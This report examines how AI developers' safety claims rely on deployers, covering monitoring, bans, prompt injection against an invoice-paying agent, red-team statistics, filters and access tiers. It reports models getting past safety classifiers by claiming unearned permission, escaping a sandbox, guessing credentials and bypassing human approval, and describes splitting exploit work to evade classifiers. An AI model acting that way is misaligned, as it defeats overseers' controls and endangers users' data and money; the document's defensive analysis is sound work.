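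The customer may then hold the only useful evidence. Suppose a hospital's note-taking agent opens the wrong patient's record, and the hospital receives an alert with no reason. If the hospital has logged the agent's tool calls with OpenAI's request IDs, it can find the mistake in minutes. If it has deleted its own logs too, perhaps for the same privacy reasons that led it to choose zero data retention, there may be no way to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI tells customers to keep the records they need under their own data policies. It lists request IDs, tool calls and application records for stopped requests, but does not otherwise say which records are enough.

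Zero data retention also changes how OpenAI responds to suspected cyber misuse. For most organisations, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the model once suspicious traffic passes a threshold. According to the late-November version of its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI applies the same threshold to customers with zero data retention and may also block their individual requests, sometimes in the middle of a reply. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that it cannot review conversations it has not stored, so it has to act while they are happening. Blocking individual requests partly makes up for the missing history, but it may also interrupt more legitimate security work, some of which OpenAI expects its checks to flag by mistake.

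### How a ban reaches one user or a whole organisation

An alert about misalignment concerns the agent's behaviour and does not accuse the user of anything. To act against a user who is misusing a model, OpenAI has to know which requests came from that person. Safety identifiers provide this information as follows:

1. The customer's software creates a stable, hashed code for each end user. For people trying a product without logging in, it can use a session ID instead.
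2. The software sends the code with every request. Codes do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or between sessions, so a product that uses both the Responses API and the Realtime API has to send the same code separately to each.
3. OpenAI classifies the requests by risk and can attribute suspicious ones to a particular code.
4. If a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI can delay the reply while it runs more checks.
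5. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the code, and later requests that carry it return an error.

The blocking procedure comes from the June 2026 version of a guide that OpenAI wrote before Astra. At the time, OpenAI applied these blocks to risky biological or chemical activity and could not unblock an individual identifier, so a mistake could shut a legitimate user out indefinitely. Under the milder November rules for cybersecurity, OpenAI says it may temporarily withdraw one user's access after human review and warnings, and customers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

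Identifiers make patterns in a user's requests easier to see. If one person sends 40 suspicious requests in a month through a product that sends OpenAI two million, identifiers give all 40 the same code. Without identifiers, the requests could have come from one determined person or from 40 people who each asked one odd question. The distinction matters because OpenAI looks for signs such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, and a user can build a harmful workflow from steps that look acceptable individually.

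If the customer sends no identifiers, everyone who uses its product can lose access. Under the June procedure, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels first gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI stops the whole organisation's access to the model. The November cybersecurity rules also allow OpenAI to suspend an entire organisation that has not implemented identifiers. A few abusive users could therefore cause every client of the accounting company to lose access to its assistant.

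That threat gives customers a good reason to send identifiers, and OpenAI promotes them largely as a way to avoid disruption. But OpenAI only recommends identifiers and does not require them. Leaving them out may do little harm in a tool used by ten known employees, because the employer can find the person responsible, but it matters much more in a public product with thousands of strangers. Requiring identifiers would help only partly, because an identifier does not show whether the customer has checked who the person is. An organisation that sends them can also still lose access after repeated violations.

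Blocking a code also doesn't stop the same person from returning under a new one. OpenAI tells customers that blocks are effective only if they have controls that prevent blocked users "from simply opening a new account". OpenAI cannot prevent this on its own, because it sees only the hashed code. Its general safety advice says that users should usually have to register and log in, and that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further, but OpenAI sets no minimum standard.

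### What OpenAI tells readers of the card and what it tells engineers

OpenAI discloses most of these conditions somewhere, but not always in the document where it makes its safety claims.

| Condition | In the system card's monitoring and enforcement sections | In the product documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage depends on the interface | Yes | Yes |
| Why Chat Completions is excluded | Yes | No |
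| Harm can occur before a stop | Yes | Yes |
| The application must stop further actions and avoid automatic retries | No | Yes |
| Alerts need setting up | Says that enterprise customers can configure them | Explains the separate set-up for each project and workspace |
| Zero data retention limits explanations | Yes, in general terms | Yes, including alerts with no reason |
| Safety identifiers are optional | Says that customers "can" include them | Says that they are recommended but not required |
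| A whole organisation may lose access if it sends no identifiers | No, though it mentions harm to innocent users | Yes |
| Customers must keep blocked users from opening new accounts | No | Yes |

Some of this division is sensible. Few people assessing Astra's safety need to know which error code to look for, and an engineer should not have to read a system card to find out. The missing advice about stopped agents also weakens OpenAI's argument only slightly. OpenAI describes alignment as its main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. A customer who ignores alerts weakens that layer without making the model less aligned.

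A more serious omission is that OpenAI relies on bans without saying that some of them need the customer's cooperation. For biological and chemical risks, OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single response getting past one defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make that process difficult in its generally available products. Refusals and blocks on content work without the customer's help, and OpenAI can always cut off a whole customer. But a ban on one end user of an API product depends on two controls the customer is assumed to maintain, which are sending identifiers and keeping banned people from signing up again.

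How much this weakens the argument depends on how many public products send identifiers and how long their banned users stay out. OpenAI reports neither figure in the card's section on enforcement. It says there that identifiers let it direct enforcement at specific end users, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that a ban keeps the person out. An engineer who reads the product guide learns that their company should stop blocked users from returning, but has little reason to suspect that OpenAI's argument about biological weapons relies partly on those bans. OpenAI could tell both readers by stating the condition in the card and linking to it from the guide.

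## Permissions, isolation and human approval around agents

Alerts and bans take effect only after someone has noticed a problem. The harm an agent can do before then depends largely on what the deployer has connected it to. If a model can only draft emails, a person still has to send them, but a single bad output from the same model can lose the company money if the deployer has given it a login to the company's bank account.

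A deployer connects an agent to other systems by giving it tools, files, network access and credentials (the passwords and keys the tools use to log in). The deployer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and websites the agent's code can reach.

The deployer's own software runs the tools, so it can refuse the agent's requests. A payment service that rejects every transfer above $2,000 does so whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker misled it, but a system prompt with the same limit works only if the model follows it.

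### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and may act on it as if the user had asked.

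The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the email as text in the same input, and must distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. The attacker needs no account with the deployer because the harmful request comes from an innocent user's account, so identity checks and bans do not keep the attacker out. The attacker can also send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

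Developers train models to ignore such instructions but do not expect training to be enough. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune and recommended several layers of protection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Deployers therefore have to plan for injections that succeed. Anthropic considers an agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user, and many useful business agents do both.

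### An agent that reads email and pays invoices

Suppose the accounting company from the earlier example adds an agent that pays suppliers. The agent searches the owner's mailbox for invoices, opens the attachments and calls a payment service. It can fail in several ways, which need different controls.

| What goes wrong | Control that stops it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction tells the agent to forward the owner's emails to a stranger | A mail credential that can read but not send | The agent leaks data through another tool |
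| A fake invoice asks for payment to a new bank account | The payment service pays only accounts the owner has confirmed | A supplier on the list inflates a bill |
| The agent misreads $480.00 as $48,000 | A limit on each payment and on each day's total | Smaller errors go through |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | The payment service rejects repeated invoice numbers | The supplier reissues the bill under a new number |
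| An attachment runs code that looks for passwords and sends them out | A sandbox with no stored credentials and no open internet access | The agent misuses the tools it is allowed to use |
| The service that checks payments stops working | Payments wait until it is back | Suppliers get their money late |

The list of confirmed accounts gives the most protection against theft, because a thief usually needs the money to reach a new account. It works only if the agent cannot edit the list. If the agent has a tool for adding suppliers, a thief can inject an instruction to add him as a supplier and then pay him.

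Spending limits also need to cover an agent's total payments. With a cap of $2,000 per payment and no daily limit, an agent could lose $100,000 by sending 50 payments. A daily limit of $5,000 would block the third $2,000 payment.

The company could also split the job between two agents. One reads the mail and fills in fixed fields for the supplier, amount and invoice number. The other receives only those fields and makes the payment, so a paragraph of hidden instructions never reaches the agent that can spend money. The company has to keep the limits because a false amount can still reach that agent.

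The model's developer cannot set any of these limits from its own servers, because it does not know which suppliers the owner trusts or what she normally pays them.

### Results with and without added safeguards

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with two safeguards against prompt injection. The first is a set of probes that inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The second is a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls before they run. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

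| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Successful attempts without the safeguards | Successful attempts with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios (probes) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios (probes) |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios (probes) |
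| Browser use | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, in 10 scenarios | 0% (auto mode) |

The coding and computer-use attacks came from Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios themselves.

In both coding tests, the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, only two fewer than without the probes. The share of attempts that succeed is the more useful measure for a deployer worried about one email sent to many customers, while the number of scenarios breached is more informative if a determined attacker can keep trying against the same company.

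Anthropic considers these coding tests deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually cannot practise on their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That second reason holds only if someone is looking for repeated attempts, and in a customer's product that job falls at least partly to the customer.

The absence of breaches in the browser test is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Anthropic first generated the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, no breaches in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 2.7%. Anthropic also found that the attacks that succeeded without auto mode were all in low-severity scenarios, but in a deployer's product, the severity depends on the agent's permissions.

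Another safeguard made the coding results worse. When Anthropic's classifier for cyber misuse flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests and accounted for every successful attack, which implies that it followed the injected instruction nearly nine times in ten. Fable 5.1 followed none of the injections in the 2,826 requests it answered itself. The safeguard against malicious users exposed innocent users to a model that was easier to hijack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

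Gray Swan's separate benchmark covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that worked well against different models in public competitions. The switch to Opus 4.8 made no noticeable difference on this benchmark. Without protections specific to prompt injection, Fable 5.1 followed 0.1% of injections on the first attempt, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. If real attacks worked at the 0.1% rate, an email containing an injection and read by 10,000 agents would hijack about ten of them.

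The same benchmark shows how much a score depends on the choice of attacks. The Decoder reported a 2.0% success rate for attackers given 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. After Anthropic began reporting nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the rate for the same model was 4.8%.

Progress has still been fast. VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's February 2026 tests of computer use, in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The scenarios and attackers may have changed since then, but two successes in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 is a far lower rate.

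### Why the companies' figures are hard to compare

In OpenAI's internal test of attacks hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra raised the share of attacks resisted from 96.23% to 99.79%. OpenAI generated the attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so Astra may do worse against attackers whose methods are less familiar. OpenAI doesn't report how Astra performs on this test with added safeguards, so a deployer can't tell how much an extra filter would help.

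Attacks that a user types directly are a separate problem, and OpenAI puts Astra's resistance to those at 99.99%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but more often on attacks that arrived through tools, which is where an invoice agent is mostly exposed.

Astra's 0.21% and Fable 5.1's 9.26% do not show that Astra is 44 times safer. VentureBeat made a similar point about earlier models from the same companies, which were tested against different attackers in different settings.

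Google has published less that a deployer can use. VentureBeat found that Google discussed prompt injection under mitigations in its Gemini 3 card but gave no success rate. Anthropic's system card reports that attackers with 15 attempts breached a later Google model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, 9.2% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. That was the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic, and most were between 24% and 53%. But these figures come from a competitor, and Anthropic does not know whether the other companies' models ran with extra safeguards.

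Fable 5.1 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November. A deployer that switches models needs the new model's results, because a newer model can be weaker in some respects. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, but Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that it became worse at resisting instructions in text that users paste in themselves.

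If the owner copies a supplier's email into the chat and asks what she owes, the instruction hidden in the email arrives as part of her own message. Anthropic says its probes inspect tool results, so they may never examine the instruction.

### Which safeguards a customer gets

A customer's agent has the benefit of the model's training on any access route. The added safeguards are less certain.

| Safeguard | In the developer's own products | In an agent that a customer builds on the API |
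|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | In many products, and always in Claude Cowork | Anthropic does not say in the card's prompt injection section |
| Anthropic's auto mode | The default in Claude Code, and available in every product that uses its Chrome connectors | Anthropic does not say in the card's prompt injection section |
| OpenAI's sandbox for Codex | Yes | The customer has to set its own file and network limits |
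| Google's layered defences for Gemini | In Workspace and the Gemini app | Google describes them only for its own products |

Anthropic tested Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, with the safeguard probes switched off to measure the model alone. The product does not run in this configuration, but it may be the closest match to what a company runs when it builds a similar agent on the API. Unless Anthropic confirms otherwise, that company should plan around the higher attack rates measured without the probes.

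Google's defences for Workspace and the Gemini app include classifiers that filter out malicious instructions, according to The Hacker News (2025). In a later post, Google described how its specialist teams search for new attacks and use them to improve Workspace's defences. A company that builds its own email agent on a Gemini model would have to find out which of these defences it gets and keep its own filters up to date.

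A deployer can meet a requirement for a prompt injection filter with one that stops very few attacks. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

### What product guides ask customers to do

OpenAI sets out the strictest duties for customers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. In its guide to cybersecurity checks, OpenAI tells them to:

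- compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before running it, and refuse unauthorised actions;
- pause ambiguous or high-risk changes until a person approves them;
- enforce independent limits on files and network access;
- keep audit logs;
- fail closed, which means refusing to proceed when review is unavailable.

Each control covers a weakness in another. Reviewing tool calls does not help if code inside an approved call can open any website, so the customer also needs network limits. If the agent keeps running when the reviewing software crashes, an attacker can bypass review by crashing that software. Logs do not prevent incidents by themselves, but the customer needs them to investigate afterwards.

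OpenAI vets customers before giving them its more permissive cyber settings, but warns that this approval "doesn’t configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". Its guide does not describe any check that approved customers have carried out the duties it lists. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialist model that OpenAI rates Critical, customers must configure a list of permitted internet addresses. This requirement is easier for OpenAI to verify because it can see where requests come from. It cannot see in the same way whether a customer's agent is in a sandbox.

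These duties do not apply to the invoice agent because it does no cybersecurity work, even though it could empty a bank account. In its general safety advice, which is milder, OpenAI recommends testing a product against attempts to redirect it and having a person review outputs "wherever possible", especially in high-stakes settings and for code. It also suggests limiting how much text a user can enter, to help avoid prompt injection. That limit would do little to protect the invoice agent, because the attacker's text arrives in an email, not in the user's input.

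Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, addresses some of this. It covers changes in the model's behaviour, including on unattended tasks and with pasted text in user messages, and offers patterns for the prompt and for the harness, the software that runs the model and its tools. A customer that changes only the model's name in its code and skips the guide could be exposed to the weakness with pasted text without noticing.

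### Human approval

Requiring a person to approve each action can fail as a safeguard when nearly every request is harmless, because people get used to clicking "approve" and stop reading. This problem is known as approval fatigue.

As an invented example, suppose the invoice agent proposes 40 payments a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent. The owner would see one fraudulent request every 50 days, among about 2,000 good ones. If she read only a quarter of the requests carefully, she would miss three frauds in four, even if she recognised every fraud she read. Now suppose the payment service automatically pays confirmed accounts within the limits and asks her only about new ones. If that leaves two requests a day and the frauds all involve new accounts, about one request in 100 is fraudulent and she has far more time to check each one.

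The owner also needs the right information to review a payment. An injected instruction can influence the agent's summary, so a request to "Pay the usual supplier $1,900" may misdescribe the payment. OpenAI advises giving reviewers easy access to the material behind an output, such as the original notes behind a summary. For a payment, the screen should show the invoice and the account number from the payment service, with a warning if the supplier's account has changed. A well-made fake invoice could still fool the owner as easily as the agent, so she may have to call the supplier on a number she already has.

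OpenAI gives no figure in either guide for how often reviewers catch a bad action, and none of Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Fable 5.1 includes a person approving the agent's actions. A deployer therefore can't estimate from these documents how much protection human approval adds. A developer that relies on customers' staff to catch what its classifiers miss would need evidence from people doing the job under normal workloads, including on busy days.

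Anthropic's auto mode replaces some of this human checking with a classifier, which avoids the problem of bored reviewers. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, since the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. But a fake invoice could get past both for the same reason if neither the email carrying it nor the resulting payment looks unusual. Only the deployer's own records would show that the account does not belong to the supposed payee.

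The agent may also bypass an approval step. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass the need for human approval, though less willing than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. When Anthropic used Fable 5.1 internally, it also found a few cases where the model got past safety classifiers, sometimes by claiming more permission than the user had given. The payment service should therefore check for a record created by the owner's own click, and never rely on the agent's claim that she agreed.

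A sandbox reduces how many decisions people have to make, because an agent can run code freely where it can do little damage. But sandboxes have flaws. One of Anthropic's testing partners caught Fable 5.1 accessing information outside its sandbox, and then discovered that Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic also found that some of its training environments had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and this habit carried over to other computer-use environments. The accounting company would be safer keeping its payment keys on a separate system that accepts only payment requests and checks each against the owner's limits.

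## Filters, instructions and restrictions that customers can change

How often a model produces harmful answers depends partly on settings outside its training, such as its instructions, its filters and the account's access level. Customers control some of these settings, so a developer may have tested a model under protections that a customer's product lacks, even though the weights are the same.

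### The instructions that claude.ai adds

Every conversation in claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat app, begins with a system prompt that Anthropic wrote, part of which concerns safety. A company that uses the same model through the API does not receive this prompt and either writes its own or uses none.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 through the API with no system prompt, and with a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt. Neither set of tests included Anthropic's production classifiers or monitoring, so the system prompt probably accounts for most of the difference in results.

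| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: response did not help with the harm | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Self-harm, single messages: harmless response | 99.30% | 100% |
| Self-harm, whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety, single messages: harmless response | 99.90% | 99.98% |
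| Child safety, whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 84% | 100% |
| Election integrity, whole conversations: appropriate throughout | 90% | 88% |

The first two rows cover single messages in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For the conversation tests, Anthropic's policy experts wrote a persona with goals and tactics, and an older Claude model played that persona. Each topic has its own marking scheme, so the 60% for self-harm and the 84% for child safety cannot be compared.

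On single harmful requests, the claude.ai prompt cut the failure rate from about 53 in 1,000 to about 5 in 1,000. Anthropic graded strictly, so many of the failures were mild. In one, the model declined to give a dose for injecting a drug but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer.

The conversation results matter more for a customer because the weakness on self-harm appeared only over a longer exchange. A company that tested its product with a few alarming messages about self-harm would see almost no problem, since the model handled 99.30% of those well even without a system prompt. The 34-point gap in the self-harm conversations is well outside the margins of error (14 points on the API and 7 on claude.ai). The election result fell from 90% to 88%, which is within the margins, so the prompt had no measurable effect there.

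Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief, though only in responses that also discouraged self-harm and pointed the user towards help. Before launch, Anthropic added a line to the claude.ai prompt that steers the model away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is. Anthropic says this partly fixed the problem. The prompt also directs users who show signs of an eating disorder to a working helpline instead of one that has closed, a detail that a customer's own prompt could easily get wrong.

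The claude.ai figures could mislead an API customer who is choosing a model. Fable 5.1, the newest of the four models that Anthropic tested in both settings, had the lowest harmless rate on the API and the second highest on claude.ai. Claude Opus 5 had a higher rate than Fable 5.1 on the API, at 96.34%, and a lower one on claude.ai, at 98.54%. The API figures are the better guide for a company that plans to write no safety instructions.

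Suppose the accounting assistant runs on Fable 5.1, and the owner writes that she cannot pay her suppliers and does not see the point of carrying on. The accounting company's system prompt has instructions for looking up invoices and keeping answers short, but none for responding to distress, because nobody at the company thought of the assistant as a product for people in distress. The model's training still applies, and Anthropic says the safeguards it would add to API traffic in production also reduce the weaknesses found in the conversation tests. Anthropic does not report the API's scores with those safeguards on, so the company cannot tell how much of the 34-point gap remains.

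Anthropic openly acknowledges this dependence and encourages developers who build on the API to apply comparable protections where users may be in distress and to add child safety safeguards to their system prompts. Its usage policy requires additional safeguards in products for children (claude.ai itself is only for adults). The reliance on the prompt predates Fable 5.1. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reported weaknesses on self-harm and child safety that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with. Both times, API customers received a model with weaker safeguards, along with advice on how to strengthen them.

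Anthropic could instead attach its safety instructions to every API request, but the right instructions vary between products. The claude.ai prompt tells the model to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation shows signs of disordered eating, and a dietitian's software may need those figures. A charity that works with drug users may want the advice on safer injection that Anthropic counted as a failure. The instructions also slightly increased unnecessary refusals, from zero to 0.34% of harmless requests. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the instructions by default and let customers remove them, so that an engineer who never thinks about the subject gets the safer version.

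Customers can already do part of this themselves by copying the claude.ai prompt, which is public. That would not guarantee the same results, since Anthropic did not test the prompt alongside another company's instructions. A customer's own prompt can also make the model behave worse. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, follows system prompts that ask it to say things it knows are false more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. If the accounting company told the assistant to say that no cheaper plan exists, the model might do so.

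### Independent comparisons of apps and APIs

Outside researchers have found less of a safety advantage for chat apps. In August 2026, Transluce, a research organisation, published a mental health evaluation of 77 variants of models from several developers. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 157 simulated users in crisis, and used automated judges to look for 14 kinds of behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their apps with their APIs. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners that point users to sources of help.

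This finding does not directly contradict the rise from 60% to 94%, though the two are hard to reconcile. Transluce's general conclusion covers several companies and many behaviours, while Anthropic measured one model with one prompt. Transluce evaluated models released no later than July 2026, so Fable 5.1 was not among them. Anthropic also revised its prompt to correct behaviour that its reviewers had noticed, and some of the gain may be specific to the situations they tested. Customers should not assume that adding a paragraph of safety instructions will produce a 34-point gain in their own products.

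The app displays the banners, so a company that builds on the API has to create its own. A developer could truthfully report that users in crisis see a helpline, even though users of the accounting assistant would not.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found large differences between results from the API and from the chat interface. It concluded that automated testing through the API is not enough to assess how chatbots behave in real use. Conversely, tests of ChatGPT may not show a deployer how its API product behaves. The audit also found that two conversations with nearly the same overall level of a bad behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn. A deployer that looked only at averages could miss that its product behaves well at first and gets worse as a conversation continues.

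In Transluce's results, the choice of model had a larger effect than the choice of interface. On the API, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test these older models only through the API, because the developers no longer offer them in their own apps. A customer can therefore keep serving its users a model that the developer has dropped from its own app. Customers have to switch to newer models themselves, and the developer's latest system card will not describe the products of those who haven't.

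### Content filters and other companies' clouds

Customers can adjust some of the filters that check text entering or leaving a model. In late 2025, the default settings depended heavily on which company's service a customer used.

| Service in late 2025 | If the customer changed nothing | What the customer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini API, with Gemini 2.5 | The adjustable filters were off | Turn on filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content |
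| OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft | Microsoft blocked hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content of medium severity or above | Adjust the thresholds, or ask Microsoft for approval to switch the filters off |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's configurable filters, called guardrails, did not apply | Create a guardrail and apply it to requests |

Google also kept some protections that customers could not adjust, including those against content that endangers children. Its adjustable filters were off by default, but Gemini still had its refusal training, so the table is not a ranking of the three services by safety. It does show that a customer who answers "we use the default filters" reveals little, because that answer meant four filters were running on Microsoft's service in 2025 but none of the adjustable ones were running on the Gemini API with Gemini 2.5.

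The two services also graded content differently, Microsoft by severity and Google by the probability that it was unsafe. On Google's scale, a mild but unmistakable insult could score higher than a serious threat in ambiguous wording. A customer that set both services to block only "high" content would therefore get different protection from each, and Google's filter might let through some of the worst material.

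By default, Microsoft turned on its detector for jailbreaks typed by the user but left off its detector for instructions hidden in documents. If the accounting company had accepted every default, its invoice agent would have had no filter for hidden instructions, the attack most likely to reach it. These settings change over time, and a company has to check the ones that apply to its own model and region.

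When a customer buys a model through another company's cloud, some of the developer's safeguards may not come with it. The model's safety training always does, but a classifier that runs beside the model comes along only if the cloud company runs it too or sends the text to the developer for checking. Account bans and the search for patterns across customers depend on who can see the traffic. In 2025, Amazon told Bedrock customers that the companies whose models it hosted had no access to customers' prompts or the models' answers. Many customers want that privacy, but it prevents the developer from noticing when one person attempts the same misuse through ten products. Amazon had its own automated abuse detection, but the developer could not vouch for the results in its system card.

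Even a developer's statement about its own safeguards may not cover every way of accessing the model. Anthropic says the switch from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 after a flagged request happens on "most interfaces", so a customer using another interface would need to ask what happens there. Suppose the accounting company moves from Anthropic's API to a cloud service to get a single bill. The model's name stays the same and the assistant gives much the same answers, so nobody at the company will know whether its protection has changed unless someone compares the two services' safeguards.

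### Downloadable weights

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, others can run it without the developer's servers, and the developer cannot correct a mistake after release. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Its argument for their safety avoids much of the dependence on deployers, at least for the gravest risks. OpenAI assumed that an attacker would retrain the model, so it retrained the larger model itself to be as useful as possible for biological and cyber attacks. It concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework.

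That argument doesn't depend on whether deployers run a filter, because its premise is that the model could not do enough damage even without one. For less extreme harms, the gpt-oss model card did rely on deployers. OpenAI warned that some of them would have to add their own safeguards to match the protection built into its API and products. It also told them to filter the model's raw reasoning before showing it to users, because OpenAI had not trained that reasoning to follow its content policies.

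Meta gave deployers more responsibility in its documents for Llama 3.1, which it released in 2024. It wrote that such models were not designed to be deployed on their own and that it expected developers to add safeguards when they built agents. Meta supplied some of these safeguards. Llama Guard is a model that classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, Prompt Guard checks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, and Code Shield checks for insecure code. A deployer could download Llama without any of them, and the model would still run.

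A deployer can also weaken the training by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found some loss of safety after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. They also showed that ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 to train on through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, were enough to undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal training. Developers have since changed both their models and their services, but the experiment still gives a deployer good reason to repeat its safety tests after any further training. If the accounting company fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 polite emails about invoices, the developer's published refusal rates will have been measured on the model as it was before that fine-tuning.

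For open-weight models, assumed controls can protect the customers of an honest company that runs Llama Guard and keeps it up to date, but they cannot stop a criminal who downloads the weights, because he is the deployer and will not filter his own use. For severe misuse, a developer can only argue, as OpenAI has, that the model lacks the ability to help cause such harm even after hostile retraining. That argument can weaken after release if attackers find better training methods or connect the old model to better tools, and the developer cannot then recall the weights.

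### One model with two levels of access

When a model is too capable to offer everyone in full, developers can also vary what it will do according to who is using it. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the clearest example because they have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, it said organisations could apply through two recently expanded programmes, one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

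Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard has two steps. A probe examines the model's internal activity on all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate classifier, which takes the probe's result into account when determining whether to block the conversation. The safeguard intervened so consistently in Anthropic's capability tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8.

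Tests of Mythos 5.1 show how much capability those safeguards restrict. In one test, Anthropic gave the model crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's other defences, so these were not complete attacks on a normal copy of Firefox. Even so, an approved customer may be able to use the capability that the classifier restricts.

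Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws with Fable 5.1's help. It did not obtain a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers got partway by dividing the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix for the flaw and a test of that fix, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker second model supplied the critical steps.

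Anthropic expects that weaker models would produce comparable results unaided, which would mean that Fable 5.1 added little, but it doesn't report testing this. The result still supports the earlier concern about products that split a job into small tasks, because the classifier receives much the same input from those products as it did from the testers.

Anthropic also decides what to block based on the access a user seems to have. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, for any user. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form vendors usually distribute, because attackers more often have to work from those. Having the source code is a rough sign that someone is entitled to examine a program, though a weak one for open-source software, whose code anyone can download. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine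 compiled programs.

A third way to reach the model's abilities is through Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use it. The product's narrowness partly replaces the vetting used elsewhere, because the customer receives a report and a proposed fix and cannot freely prompt Mythos. The fixes are meant for human review, which the customer has to provide.

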